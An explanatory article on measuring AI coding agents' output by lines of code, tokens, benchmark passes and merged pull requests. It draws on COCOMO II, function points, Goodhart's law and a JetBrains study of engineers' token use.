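# Lines of Code and Task Counts as Measures of AI Coding Agents' Output

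## Coding agents and the counts used to score them

A coding agent is an AI system that works through a software task over many steps, reading files, editing code and running tools. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. The people who buy, manage and study these agents usually score them by counting the lines of code they wrote, the benchmark tasks they passed, or the code changes that projects accepted from them. Software engineers have long objected to judging human programmers by such counts.

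For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners from 12 organizations who build software engineering agents, between February and May 2026. One interviewee, identified only as P8, said that AI-generated code at one organization had grown from roughly four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, or 180 million a year, about 45 times the earlier rate. P8 could not put a monetary value on the increase, saying, "I also don't know what the delta is worth." P8 considered a jump in the number an early warning that deserves attention, but would not use it to manage anyone's performance.

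These figures are one person's account, and the larger one is a projection. They also cover only AI-generated code, so part of the growth may be code that engineers would otherwise have written themselves. But P8's organization would have had the same difficulty judging what the new lines were worth if the code had grown tenfold instead.

### From a task to a merged change

A coding agent runs a language model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's Codex. The agent puts the user's request into a prompt, which reaches the model as a sequence of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it outputs a tool call, the agent runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the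 model writes a final message.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user asking Claude Code to "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Larger tasks can take dozens of such actions in sequence. The final message indicates only that the agent has stopped. Most software projects have a separate procedure for deciding whether the code is good.

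Suppose customers of a web shop complain that the order export drops its last row, and an engineer assigns the complaint to Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in its own temporary computing environment, where it can explore the code, change it and run automated tests. It edits some *lines*. Physical lines are lines as typed and logical lines are statements, so a statement typed over three lines counts as three physical lines or one logical line. When the agent saves a set of edits, it makes a *commit*, a record of what changed, when, and under whose name. A *test* is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. Here, a test might export five orders and check that five rows come out.

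The agent then submits its proposed code change to the project as a *pull request* (PR). In *review*, other people comment on the proposal and approve it or ask for changes. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* also describes a round in which the agent revises its code in response. A *merge* adds the change to the project's code. The shop's customers still have the broken export until a *release*, when the shop gives them the new version of its software.

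According to GitHub's glossary, administrators can require an approving review and passing tests before a merge, but a project may leave this setting off. A merge therefore does not by itself show that anyone read the change. The glossary also describes how reverting a pull request opens a new pull request that undoes the first. If the project merges both, its count of merges rises by two with no net change to the software.

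### The chain from tokens to value

Each stage of this path produces something that can be counted. The table lists these counts in order, starting with what goes into the work and ending with the results people want.

| Count | What it records | Input or output |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | Text that the model read and wrote | Input |
| Lines written | Source lines that the agent added or changed | Output of the agent |
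| Tasks passed | Benchmark tasks on which the agent's change passes the tests | Output in a trial setting |
| Pull requests merged | Proposed changes that became part of a project | Output that a project took in |
| Software released | Versions that reached users | Output that users receive |
| Value to users | What people can now do, or do better | The purpose of the work |

Tokens are an input, like working hours or electricity. The model's provider logs the tokens sent and received in every exchange and bills for them. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that the organization paying the bill usually sees the number of tokens but not what the exchange was for. A session can also use many tokens without making progress, because Codex, for example, sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new query.

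Some companies nevertheless treat token use as an achievement. Agarwal and colleagues report that Meta employees competed for first place in token use on a dashboard that one of the employees had made, which came down after press reports. They also report that Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending targets. All else being equal, an engineer who uses twice the tokens for the same repair has worked less efficiently. Token counts also leave out the engineer's time, which is also an input.

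Lines written are the first output in the chain. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* calls them a "directional measure" of what Copilot produces. With code completion, a person sees a suggestion and accepts or ignores it. An agent edits the files directly, often several times, so GitHub counts its edits without waiting for anyone to accept them. Lines are an odd output because somebody has to maintain them. If two versions of the export work equally well, the shop will normally prefer the shorter one.

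Counts of tasks passed come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with automatic marking. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) describes SWE-bench as drawing its tasks from real issues and pull requests on GitHub. The agent submits a patch (a set of edits) for each task, and the pass rate is the share of tasks on which the patch passes the project's tests. Users normally never receive these patches, because the project's developers have already fixed the problems, so benchmark passes are not part of the chain.

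Merged pull requests are a count used in real projects. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics* include an "adoption multiplier", which compares engaged Copilot users with passive ones, partly by the number of pull requests they merge per month. GitHub labels this figure "code shipped", although a merged change may not reach users until a later release.

The DevOps Research and Assessment program (DORA) provides established measures for releases, including how often a team deploys its software and what proportion of those deployments cause failures. Third Bit's *Defining Productivity*, a teaching text on research into programming, rates these above raw counts of activity because they are tied to what customers experience. It adds that a team can score well on them while building the wrong product. They don't measure value, which is where P8 got stuck. The web shop's customers wanted a complete export,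 and none of the logs records whether they got one.

The later counts are closer to what people care about, but they take longer to obtain and are harder to attribute to the agent. By the time of a release, reviewers, testers and product managers have also contributed to the result. Lines and tokens are available the same day for every user and model, which largely explains why they are so common on dashboards.

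### Productivity, proxies and Goodhart's law

The OECD defines productivity as a ratio between the volume of output and the volume of inputs:

productivity = output ÷ input

Productivity is output divided by cost, so a team that repairs 30 bugs in 10 working days has a productivity of three bugs a day. For software, the difficulty is mostly in measuring output. *Defining productivity in software engineering* (2019) says that cost is relatively easy to measure, while output involves both quantity and quality.

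Whether one agent appears more productive than another can depend on how output is measured. If two agents each repair the shop's export for $10 worth of tokens, one by changing 5 lines and the other by adding 500, they are equally productive in repairs per dollar. In lines per dollar, the second is a hundred times as productive, although it leaves the shop with 500 more lines to maintain.

A proxy is something easy to count that stands in for what one wants to know, as when a manager counts merged pull requests to measure useful features. Good proxies are indispensable, and people who use them may know that they are proxies. Anthropic concedes in *Comprendere l'impatto di Claude Code con le metriche di contribuzione* that pull requests alone are an incomplete measure of how fast developers work, but calls them "a close proxy" for what engineering teams care about: shipping features, fixing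 bugs and pleasing users faster.

A proxy's construct validity is the degree to which it captures what it is said to measure. Lines written per day have little construct validity as a measure of productivity, since a programmer can write more lines by making the code worse. For agents, *Confident and Wrong* (2026) distinguishes the hidden quantity, which is the agent's chance of really fixing the problem, from an easily observed indicator of it, such as whether the agent submitted a patch. It then checks the indicator against a criterion, in this case whether the patch passes the project's full test suite. Passing the suite is also a proxy, though it is the closest available to the truth and much better than submission.

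The same framework separates validity from reliability, which means getting the same value from repeated measurements. An agent that submits the same wrong patch in all five runs produces a very reliable submission count. Steady numbers on a dashboard are therefore no evidence that they measure the right thing.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, once a company rewards merged pull requests, its engineers have a reason to split one change into five. People often confuse this problem with low validity, where the measure is a poor one even if nobody responds to it. Third Bit tells the story of Bill Atkinson, who wrote the QuickDraw graphics library at Apple in the early 1980s, when the company measured its programmers by lines of code per day. Atkinson replaced 2,000 lines with a shorter and faster algorithm and submitted a timesheet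 that showed -2000. Lines of code would have been a poor measure of that work even if Apple had attached no importance to the count. Goodhart's law applies only when people respond to the measure, and their response can make a proxy unreliable even if it used to work fairly well.

Several parties can respond to the counts used to score coding agents. An engineer can run an agent on pointless work to climb a ranking of token use. Agarwal and colleagues mention reports of employees inflating their usage, though they treat these as anecdotal. A manager can ask for smaller pull requests. The company that trains the model can train it toward a benchmark, which changes the agent's behavior for every customer at once.

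### Which purposes the counts have to serve

The old objection to counting a programmer's lines of code may apply to coding agents for some uses of the score but not for others.

Model companies almost always present benchmark results with a new release, and Hua (2026) observes in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* that people interpret a higher score as a sign that the model will help developers get more done. A buyer choosing between models needs a count that ranks them correctly. A count can overstate every model's output by a third and still be useful for this purpose, but it will misrank models if it favors those that write at length.

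Judging whether an agent was worth adopting is harder for a company than ranking agents. Anthropic offers its dashboard of merged pull requests and lines of code to help answer the question "Is this tool worth the investment?" To answer it, a manager needs to know what would have happened without the tool and what the tool cost, including the hours that colleagues spent reviewing its work. Even a correct ranking of agents doesn't provide this information.

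People who track AI progress compare agents from different years, so they need a count that means the same thing even as agents, tasks and users' habits change. Lyu and colleagues, for example, cite the share of merged code at Anthropic that Claude Code wrote as a sign of how far adoption has gone. Such a share can rise because agents have become more capable or because engineers have chosen to hand over more work.

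Parts of the old objection concern software itself and should hold whether a person or an agent writes it. A ten-line repair can be worth more than a thousand-line feature, as Third Bit notes, and a decision made today may affect the number of defects six months from now. Other parts concern people and may not apply to agents. Counts of code miss much of a programmer's work, such as reading, attending meetings and helping colleagues, whereas an agent's reading and searching leave a record. Barry Boehm's cost model COCOMO II used lines of code to predict human effort, but an agent's effort may have no such relation to length. Peter Drucker, the management writer, had human workers in mind when he argued that in knowledge work one must settle quality before counting quantity. Unlike a programmer, an agent can attempt the same task fifty times with no memory of its earlier attempts, so a manager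 can see how much the results vary. This requires only the tokens and the time to check the answers.

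## COCOMO II: lines of code as a predictor of effort

Managers have to estimate the cost of a software project before anyone writes the program. *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* (Boehm and Valerdi, 2008) lists 15 prominent models for this from 1965 to 1985. One is Barry Boehm's 1981 Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO). Its successor, COCOMO II, uses a program's expected length in lines of code to estimate the months of human work needed to build it.

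Lines of code are therefore an input to the calculation. A higher count makes the project more expensive. It earns the team no credit.

### From size to person-months

The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives the formula in two parts:

PM = A × Size^E × (product of the effort multipliers)

E = B + 0.01 × (sum of the scale factors)

PM is the effort in person-months of 152 working hours each, and Size is in thousands of source lines of code (KSLOC). The constants A = 2.94 and B = 0.91 come from a calibration on 161 projects whose actual effort the center knew.

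The exponent E determines how fast effort grows with size. Effort is proportional to size when E is 1 and grows faster than size when E is higher, because people on larger projects spend more time communicating and fitting the parts together. E depends on five scale factors, which cover how familiar the kind of product is, how flexible its requirements are, how early the team resolves the main design risks, how well the parties cooperate, and how mature the organization's working process is. At nominal (average) ratings, their values are 3.72, 3.04, 4.24, 3.29 and 4.68, which add up to 18.97. E is then 0.91 + 0.01 × 18.97, or about 1.10, and doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2.14.

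These factors greatly affect the effort needed for large projects. For a program of 100 KSLOC, the manual estimates 194 person-months if all five have their best ratings and 832 if all five have their worst. A team with the worst ratings would produce less than a quarter as many lines per person-month as one with the best, mostly because of conditions that no single programmer controls.

The 17 effort multipliers adjust the result for the product, the computers it runs on, the people and the project. Each is 1.00 at its nominal rating. Product complexity ranges from 0.73 to 1.74, and programmer capability ranges from 1.34 for a team at the 15th percentile to 0.76 for a team at the 90th. The formula therefore accounts for how good the programmers are separately from the number of lines.

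Earlier models show why estimators needed so many adjustments. Boehm and Valerdi describe one from the Systems Development Corporation, based on 169 programs, in which moving a program from the 80th to the 60th percentile of complexity roughly halved its estimated effort. By the late 1970s, some organizations also found that their teams wrote complex software faster than simple software, because they had put their best people on the hardest projects. A manager who looked only at lines per month could have mistaken the effect of better programmers for an effect of complexity.

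### What counts as a line

The manual's counting rules follow from its stated goal of measuring "the amount of intellectual work put into program development". Estimators count logical statements and leave out comments and blank lines. They also leave out test programs that the customer never receives, unless the team built them with the same care as the product.

Code taken from elsewhere counts in part. Estimators convert it into the number of new lines that would have taken the same effort, in two steps:

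AAF = 0.4 × DM + 0.3 × CM + 0.3 × IM

equivalent new lines = adapted lines × [AA + AAF × (1 + 0.02 × SU × UNFM)] ÷ 100

DM and CM are the percentages of the design and the code that the team changes, and IM is the integration work as a percentage of the normal amount. AA covers the work of judging whether the old code is suitable. SU is a penalty for code that is hard to understand, from 10 to 50, and UNFM is the programmer's unfamiliarity with that code, from 0 to 1. This version of the formula applies when AAF is 50 or less.

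Suppose a team adapts 10,000 existing lines, changing 10% of the design and 20% of the code and doing 30% of the normal integration work, so that AAF is 19. Suppose also that AA is 4 and the programmers have never seen the code before. The work is equivalent to writing 2,680 new lines if the code is very clear, and 4,200 if it is very obscure. This difference makes sense in a forecast, since obscure code takes longer to change. But if equivalent lines were used as a score, the team would perversely get more credit for working on a worse program, perhaps one it had written itself.

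Discarded code raises a similar problem. If a project delivers 100,000 lines but throws away another 20,000 because the requirements changed, the estimator enters a size of 120,000. The programmers did the extra work, so a prediction of effort has to include it, even though the customer receives only 100,000 lines.

### The same functions in half the code

Suppose two teams build the same program, with 100 functions, under nominal conditions. One team writes 10,000 lines, and the other finds a simpler design that needs 5,000. COCOMO II estimates about 37 person-months for the longer program (2.94 × 10^1.0997) and about 17 for the shorter one (2.94 × 5^1.0997).

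| Version of the program | Person-months | Lines per month | Functions per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines, nominal reliability | 37.0 | 270 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 lines, nominal reliability | 17.3 | 290 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 lines, very high reliability | 46.6 | 215 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 lines, very low reliability | 30.3 | 330 | 3.3 |

The first two teams look almost equally productive in lines per month, but the team with the longer program delivers fewer than half as many functions per month. The difference doesn't show up in lines per month because the unnecessary lines raise both the line count and the effort.

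The last two rows change only the reliability the customer requires. In the manual, the "very high" rating applies only to software whose failure would put human life at risk. Its multiplier of 1.26 lowers the rate from 270 to about 215 lines a month, because making the same 10,000 lines dependable takes more work. The "very low" rating, for software whose failure would be only a slight inconvenience, has a multiplier of 0.82, which raises the rate to 330. A manager who ranked the teams by lines per month would therefore put the team writing the least reliable software first.

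Counting functions instead of lines would remove the reward for length, but a team would still appear less productive when the customer asks for more dependable software, with functions per month falling from 2.7 to 2.1. A team that leaves many documentation needs unmet gets an effort multiplier of 0.81, so it appears more productive in both lines and functions per month, although according to the manual the savings will generally lead to extra maintenance costs.

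### Lines spent, and other objections

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra criticized lines per month as a very costly measure of productivity because it encourages programmers to write "insipid code". His deeper objection was that managers treated lines of code as "lines produced" when they should have regarded them as "lines spent".

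Dijkstra's view of lines of code is close to COCOMO II's formula, where additional lines also add to the cost. He criticizes managers who treat the line count as output.

Other critics objected that line counts make programming languages hard to compare. In their paper on token spend, Agarwal and colleagues cite four works for the long-standing complaint that these counts penalize expressive languages and encourage padding. The four include a 1979 paper by Allan Albrecht, Capers Jones's *Programming Productivity* (1986) and a 2004 paper by Cem Kaner and Walter Bond.

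Function points are the best-known alternative to lines of code. They measure a program by what passes between it and its users, regardless of programming language. An analyst counts five kinds of item and weights each one by its complexity. At average complexity, an input or an inquiry counts for 4 points, an output for 5, a file the program maintains for 10, and a file it shares with another system for 7. If the web shop's order system has eight inputs, five outputs, four inquiries, two files of its own and one shared file, its size is 32 + 25 + 16 + 20 + 7 = 100 function points.

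The COCOMO II manual includes a table, taken from a later book by Jones, of the typical number of lines per function point in different languages: 320 for basic assembly language, 128 for C, 53 for Java and 27 for Perl. The shop's system would therefore need about 12,800 lines in C or 5,300 in Java. At nominal settings, COCOMO II gives about 49 person-months for the C version and 18 for the Java version. The C team writes 264 lines per person-month and the Java team 288. These rates again look alike, although the Java team delivers more than twice as many function points per person-month.

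In practice, the slower team may even write more lines per month. COCOMO II scales all effort with size, but finding out what the shop's staff need takes about as long whichever language the programmers use. Suppose this work takes 10 months, and programmers then write 1,000 lines a month in either language. The C project takes 22.8 months and averages 561 lines a month, while the Java project takes 15.3 months and averages 346. The Java team finishes a third sooner but appears almost 40% less productive.

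Function points also have weaknesses. Boehm and Valerdi consider them a good match for business applications, which tend to have simple internal logic, but less suitable for scientific or real-time control software. Function points also don't measure whether a function works. The shop's order export counts for 5 points whether or not it drops the last row, and repairing it adds none. Counting every item that a repair touches can lead to large overestimates, according to the manual, because small changes can touch many items. The difficulty of counting repairs is a serious drawback for scoring coding agents, which often work on them.

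Agarwal and colleagues cite Kaner and Bond's *Software engineering metrics: What do they measure and how do we know?* for the principle that a convenient indicator isn't automatically a valid proxy. By that standard, the evidence that lines of code predict effort doesn't show that they measure productivity. Productivity is output divided by effort, and a count that closely tracks effort may carry little information about that ratio.

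### Boehm's definition, and the case for keeping line counts

Smith and Carette (2020) report in *Long-term Productivity for Long-term Impact* that Boehm's 1987 article, *Improving Software Productivity*, defined productivity as the usual ratio of output to input. The inputs were labor, computers, supplies and other support, all in present-value dollars. Boehm let each project's manager decide whether to include costs such as requirements analysis, documentation and project management. For output, he mentioned several options, including delivered source instructions, measures of code complexity and function points.

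Lines of code became the only measure of output largely through custom, not through Boehm's definition. *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century* quotes a 1992 standard from the engineering association IEEE that uses the same ratio, and adds that outputs are most often expressed as source lines or a similar count. Boehm's list of inputs also suits coding agents well because it includes computers, so a company's token bill belongs there alongside its salaries.

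Smith and Carette reject all the output measures on Boehm's list. They argue that counting lines discourages programmers from using an existing library, shortening the code or spending time on a requirements document, although each of these can give users more for less total effort. This objection applies to lines as a measure of output and does not weaken the case for using them to estimate effort.

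That case is mainly empirical. Boehm and Valerdi report that COCOMO II's effort estimates came within 30% of the actual figure for 75% of the 161 projects, and for 80% after local calibration. The center used these same projects to set the constants, so accuracy on new projects may well be lower. Still, a manager with a rough estimate can refuse an impossible deadline, or notice halfway through that a project is in trouble. Cost estimators have continued to use line counts for such purposes. The US Air Force's cost manual, AFCAA (2012), has sections on counting logical and physical lines and on the size inputs of COCOMO II and three other models.

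Programmers also have less reason to pad their code when the line count is an estimate, because a manager who enters 10,000 lines into COCOMO II before a project starts does not reward anyone for reaching that number. However, nobody knows the program's final length at that stage, and Boehm and Valerdi call early size estimation a major challenge.

The relation between lines and effort also changes with the way people write software. When teams began to assemble programs from reusable components, productivity rose and the existing models became less accurate until researchers revised and recalibrated them. Boehm and Valerdi expected every later reinvention of the field to have the same effect, although Boehm had once hoped that estimation errors would keep shrinking as data accumulated, as astronomers' errors in predicting the planets had.

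### When a machine writes the lines

COCOMO II excludes the output of source code generators and instead counts the directives a person gave the generator. For a coding agent, the closest equivalent would be to count the engineer's instructions and ignore the code. The center admitted that directives were difficult to count in highly visual programming systems. Instructions in ordinary language would be even harder to count, since a one-sentence instruction could be for a new button or a new payment system.

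The manual also describes a case in which COCOMO greatly overestimated effort because a tool did most of the translation. In a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the tool automatically translated 80% of a program, or 13,131 COBOL statements. COCOMO estimated 152 person-months, but the project took 35. The center therefore gave automatic translation a separate rate of 2,400 statements per person-month, about nine times the 270 in the worked example. It could set such a rate because translation is a narrow task. Even so, the share of code the tool could translate fell from 96% to 50% when the new system was to be interactive.

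Coding agents do a much wider range of work than the tools COCOMO II allows for, and its allowance is far too small for them. The best rating for software tools multiplies the estimated effort by 0.78, a saving of 22%. The organization of P8, the interviewee who described a rise in AI-generated code, projected 15 million lines of it a month. At 270 lines per person-month, that would be the output of more than 55,000 programmers. It is much more likely that each line takes less human effort and that some of the lines would not exist if people had to type them.

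When an agent writes the code, lines of code might still predict the hours that people spend instructing it and checking its work, or they might predict how many tokens it uses. There is little evidence about the hours, because companies seldom record engineers' time by task. Agarwal and colleagues have data on token use.

### Tokens, commits and lines at JetBrains

JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, routes its engineers' coding-agent calls through an internal gateway that counts the tokens. Agarwal and colleagues combined these counts with repository records for 404 engineers over the five weeks from June 29 to August 2, 2026. They measured output mainly by the number of commits, but also had the number of lines changed. They first compared each engineer's weeks with one another, which removes lasting differences in role and habits, and then compared engineers with each other.

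In weeks when an engineer made twice their usual number of commits, they used about 20% more tokens. In weeks when they used twice their usual number of tokens, they made about 10% more commits. If tokens and commits rose in proportion, both increases would be 100%.

At nominal settings, COCOMO II's exponent is 1.10, so doubling the lines of code multiplies the predicted human effort by 2.14. At JetBrains, the corresponding exponent for tokens and lines changed was 0.19, so doubling the lines was associated with only about 14% more tokens. The comparison is loose because COCOMO II describes whole projects, while the JetBrains figure describes individual engineers' weeks. Even so, the relation seems too weak to support a cost model for tokens.

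Noise in the data could make the relation between spending and commits look weaker than it is. An engineer can save the same work as one commit or as ten, and this randomness pushes the estimate toward zero. Using lines changed to correct for it raised the estimate for commits from 0.26 to 0.48, still less than half of what proportional growth would require. Delay does not explain the weak relation either, because spending and commits were most closely related on the same day and the relation had disappeared after about four working days.

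The researchers sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, the week at the 90th percentile of token use used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as the week at the 10th. Commits, lines changed, commits linked to bugs and days with a commit together explained 38% of the variation in token use between engineers and 13% of the variation from week to week. Adding the engineer's role and team did not improve the prediction. Heavy users mostly remained heavy users throughout the five weeks.

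One reason for the weak relation is that very few of the tokens are code. Text generated by the model made up less than 1% of the total, and the typical call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. The rest is context, most of it earlier material that the agent sends again with every call. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls to find the fault in the shop's export, each with 50,000 tokens of context, and then changes one line. That takes two million tokens, while adding a 500-line page in five calls of 20,000 tokens each takes only 100,000.

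Engineers also used the agents for work that produces no code. In a separate company survey, staff in technical roles evaluated the two coding agents that accounted for nearly all the metered tokens. In 63% of the evaluations, the respondent had used the agent for coding in the past week, and in 89%, for at least one other activity. The most common other activities were analyzing data, brainstorming and researching a topic. Respondents who used an agent only for coding reported saving a median of three hours that week, compared with ten for those who reported two or more other activities. These are the respondents' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time AI saves them.

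The researchers could only set bounds on how much token use was unrelated to that week's commits. Weeks without any commit accounted for 4% of all tokens. From the way each engineer's token use changed with output, they estimated that up to about two fifths did not vary with commits. Some of this may have gone to useful research or planning, and some to failed attempts. Among those who described how they had lost time, 49% mentioned wrong or low-quality output.

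Engineers chose how much to use the agents, so the study's figures are associations and don't show what would happen if a company made people spend more. The commits mix agents' code with code that engineers wrote by hand, and a heavy user who lets the agent write everything may differ from a light user who types most of it. Commit counts also don't measure quality, review or design. Some of the tokens may come from staff testing JetBrains's own AI products. The researchers had no record of the engineers' working time, which they consider the larger cost. The study shows that lines and commits are poor predictors of token use at this company, but not whether lines still predict human effort when an agent writes the code.

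### Token use on single tasks

An engineer's week includes many different tasks, which could hide a closer relation within each one. Benchmarks avoid this problem because researchers can give the same task to several agents. Agarwal and colleagues review this work, including *How do AI agents spend your money?* by Bai and colleagues (2026), which analyzes token use in agentic coding tasks.

In the studies reviewed, using more tokens does not reliably raise an agent's chance of success. Accuracy peaks at an intermediate level of token use, and failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones. Agents use the extra tokens to reopen the same files, repeat steps that have already failed, and keep writing after reaching a solution that passes. High token use on a task can therefore indicate that the agent is stuck.

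Token use also depends only weakly on how difficult human experts consider the task. It depends heavily on the model, the programming language and the scaffold (the software that runs the model in a loop). COCOMO II can allow for complexity because harder software takes people longer in a fairly regular way. A similar formula for agents would need separate constants for each combination of model and scaffold, and these would be outdated by the next release. At JetBrains, a new model arrived in the fourth of the five weeks and accounted for 45% of all spending within two weeks. Weeks on that model had about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits.

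Token counts are not even a dependable measure of the agent's cost. In one experiment that Agarwal and colleagues cite, researchers removed 38.4% of tool-output tokens, and the bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. In another comparison, the cost of a merged feature varied about 2.5-fold with the software around the model, even though the feature, review procedure and model stayed the same.

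### Token spend as a score

Despite this, some companies have treated high token use as a sign of a good engineer. Besides the rankings and minimum targets at Meta and Salesforce, Agarwal and colleagues report that executives at Nvidia and Meta have said a good engineer should use tokens worth a large share of their salary. One critic has called token spend "the lines-of-code metric of the AI era".

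Token counts, like lines of code, are easy to collect and easy to inflate. But tokens are an input, whereas lines of code are an output that, for human programmers, was related to effort closely enough to support cost models. If the association at JetBrains were causal, a target that doubled an engineer's spending would increase the engineer's commits by about 10%, with a plausible range from 2% to 25%.

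After reports that engineers were inflating their token usage, Meta told its staff it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact. Amazon closed its own leaderboard, called token usage a "deeply flawed" measure of how its teams use AI, and now asks teams to measure long-term outcomes. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer said the link between token spend and shipped features "is not there yet". Closing a leaderboard does not make token counts a better measure, since the wide spread at JetBrains arose without any spending target.

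Some vendors of analytics software report token cost per merged pull request as a return on investment, but dividing tokens by output can mislead. At JetBrains, a week with twice the usual commits had only about 1.2 times the tokens, so its tokens per commit were 40% lower, and an engineer would seem more efficient in any busy week. The ratio was also unreliable for identifying the engineers with the highest values, where a manager would be most likely to act on it. Of the 34 engineers with the highest tokens per commit in odd-numbered weeks, only 17 were still in the top tenth in even-numbered weeks. Because every token is assigned to a commit, an afternoon of useful research only makes an engineer look less efficient.

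Token counts are not much better at showing how widely a company has adopted agents. When the engineer Steve Yegge described AI adoption at Google as shallow, the company replied that 40,000 of its engineers used agents every week. Yegge answered with a threshold of four million tokens a day. They could both have been right, because a company can have many weekly users but few who pass a high threshold. At JetBrains, for example, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens. Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting the share of engineers who use agents on most working days, which does not rise merely because a new model reads more context.

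They do see a use for token counts in budgeting. The ranking of engineers in one week correlated at only 0.4 to 0.6 with the ranking in another, but totals over five weeks ranked them consistently. A manager can use such totals to predict which members of a team will need the largest budgets, much as an estimator uses lines of code to predict staffing. To find out what the money bought, the company would have to record which task each agent session served and check how the task turned out. The web shop, for example, would record the tokens used for the export repair and check whether customers now receive all their orders.

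## What line counts record when an agent writes the code

Only a small share of an agent's tokens are code, so writing twice as much code as a task needs adds little to the cost. A programmer who types every line has more reason to be brief. Line counts can therefore grow more easily with agents without the software doing anything more.

### One function in 2 lines or 19

Suppose the web shop wants to know how much its customers still owe. Two lines of Python can add up the unpaid orders:

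```python
def unpaid_total(orders):
    return sum(order.amount for order in orders if not order.paid)
```

An agent could also write the function like this:

```python
def unpaid_total(orders):
    """Calculate the total amount of all unpaid orders."""
    # Return zero if there are no orders
    if orders is None:
        return 0
    if len(orders) == 0:
        return 0

    # Start with a total of zero
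    total = 0

    # Go through the orders one by one
    for order in orders:
        # Add the amount if the order is unpaid
        if not order.paid:
            total = total + order.amount

    # Return the total
    return total
```

Both versions give the same total for any list of orders. The comments only repeat the code in English, and the check for an empty list is unnecessary because an empty list adds up to zero. The check for a missing list could do harm, because if a fault elsewhere in the program lost the orders, the shop would see a total of zero instead of an error.

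The number of lines credited to an agent depends on the counting rule and on whether someone later replaces its code with a shorter version.

| Counting rule | Short version | Long version | Long version, later replaced by the short one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 2 | 19 | 20 |
| Lines added plus lines deleted | 2 | 19 | 38 |
| Net change in lines | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Statements in the final code | 2 | 10 | 2 |

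Leaving out comments and blank lines, as COCOMO II does, only cuts the long version from 19 lines to 10. In the second row, the least efficient route gets the most credit. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that the standard way of comparing two versions of a file counts a modified line twice, as one deletion and one addition.

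An agent can also duplicate existing code. If it doesn't find `unpaid_total` when it later works on the shop's monthly report, it may write the function again under another name, leaving the shop with two copies to keep consistent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) cites an analysis that found more redundant code in agents' pull requests than in people's.

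Tests and documentation are harder to judge. Forty lines of tests for `unpaid_total` add nothing a customer can use, but they could catch a later mistake. They could also check the same easy case eight times. Third-party code copied into a project and files generated by other tools are easier to judge. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) started with 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. Removing the copied code and generated files left 644,177 lines, about a quarter fewer.

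Agents tend to submit larger changes than people. In a sample of about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025, Popescu and colleagues found a median of about 60 changed lines for people and 376 for Claude Code. Nearly half of Claude Code's pull requests touched files in Markdown, a format mostly used for documentation. But Codex's changes were slightly smaller than people's, and developers may ask agents to write code from scratch more often, which takes more lines. The difference in size therefore can't be used to measure padding.

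### The share of code written by AI

Companies often sum up their use of agents in a single percentage:

AI share = lines attributed to AI ÷ all lines counted

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines for a new page in a web shop. Before the merge, an engineer rewrites 40 of them and adds 20 more. The merged change has 120 lines, 60 from the agent and 60 from the engineer. A company that attributes each line separately reports that the agent wrote 50% of the code. If it labels whole pull requests, it reports 100%. If the engineer has switched off the agent's label and commits all the work under their own name, it reports 0%.

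Researchers who study public projects usually have to label whole pull requests. Popescu and colleagues identified agents by branch name, bot account or a note in the description. But Claude Code's users can turn the note off, and Codex often saves its work under the developer's account. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) warns that the rules for spotting agents will need frequent updates because the agents change often.

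To check how reliable such labels are, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev, a large public dataset of agents' work on GitHub, attributes to an agent. The substantive changes were all made by the agent in 67% of them, by both the agent and a person in 22%, and by a person alone in 6%. The rest were unclear. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) similarly found that developers had added their own commits to 38% of the merged Copilot pull requests in which nobody had asked the agent for changes. Code that counts as human may also include pasted output from a chatbot.

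The total used to calculate AI's share of a company's code matters just as much. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) quotes Google as reporting that AI produces 75% of its new code, and Microsoft as reporting close to 30% of its codebase. These figures are not comparable because one is a share of new code and the other is a share of all code. If a company with 10 million lines adds another million in a year and agents write 75% of the addition, they have written about 7% of the codebase.

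The AI-generated share of Google's new code has risen quickly. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) cited public statements that put it at roughly a third, like Microsoft's and Meta's. The 75% figure describes where new lines came from, not how heavily engineers edited them first or whether Google's products needed them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. A headline about the report in The Decoder, a technology news site, said over 90%, although the article itself gives the 80% figure. According to a Gaugr blog post, the figures differ because the 80% covers only lines merged into production, while Anthropic's leadership puts the share at 90% or more if scripts and experiments count too. The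 post is a weak source, but such a gap would be expected because engineers throw away many scripts without merging them.

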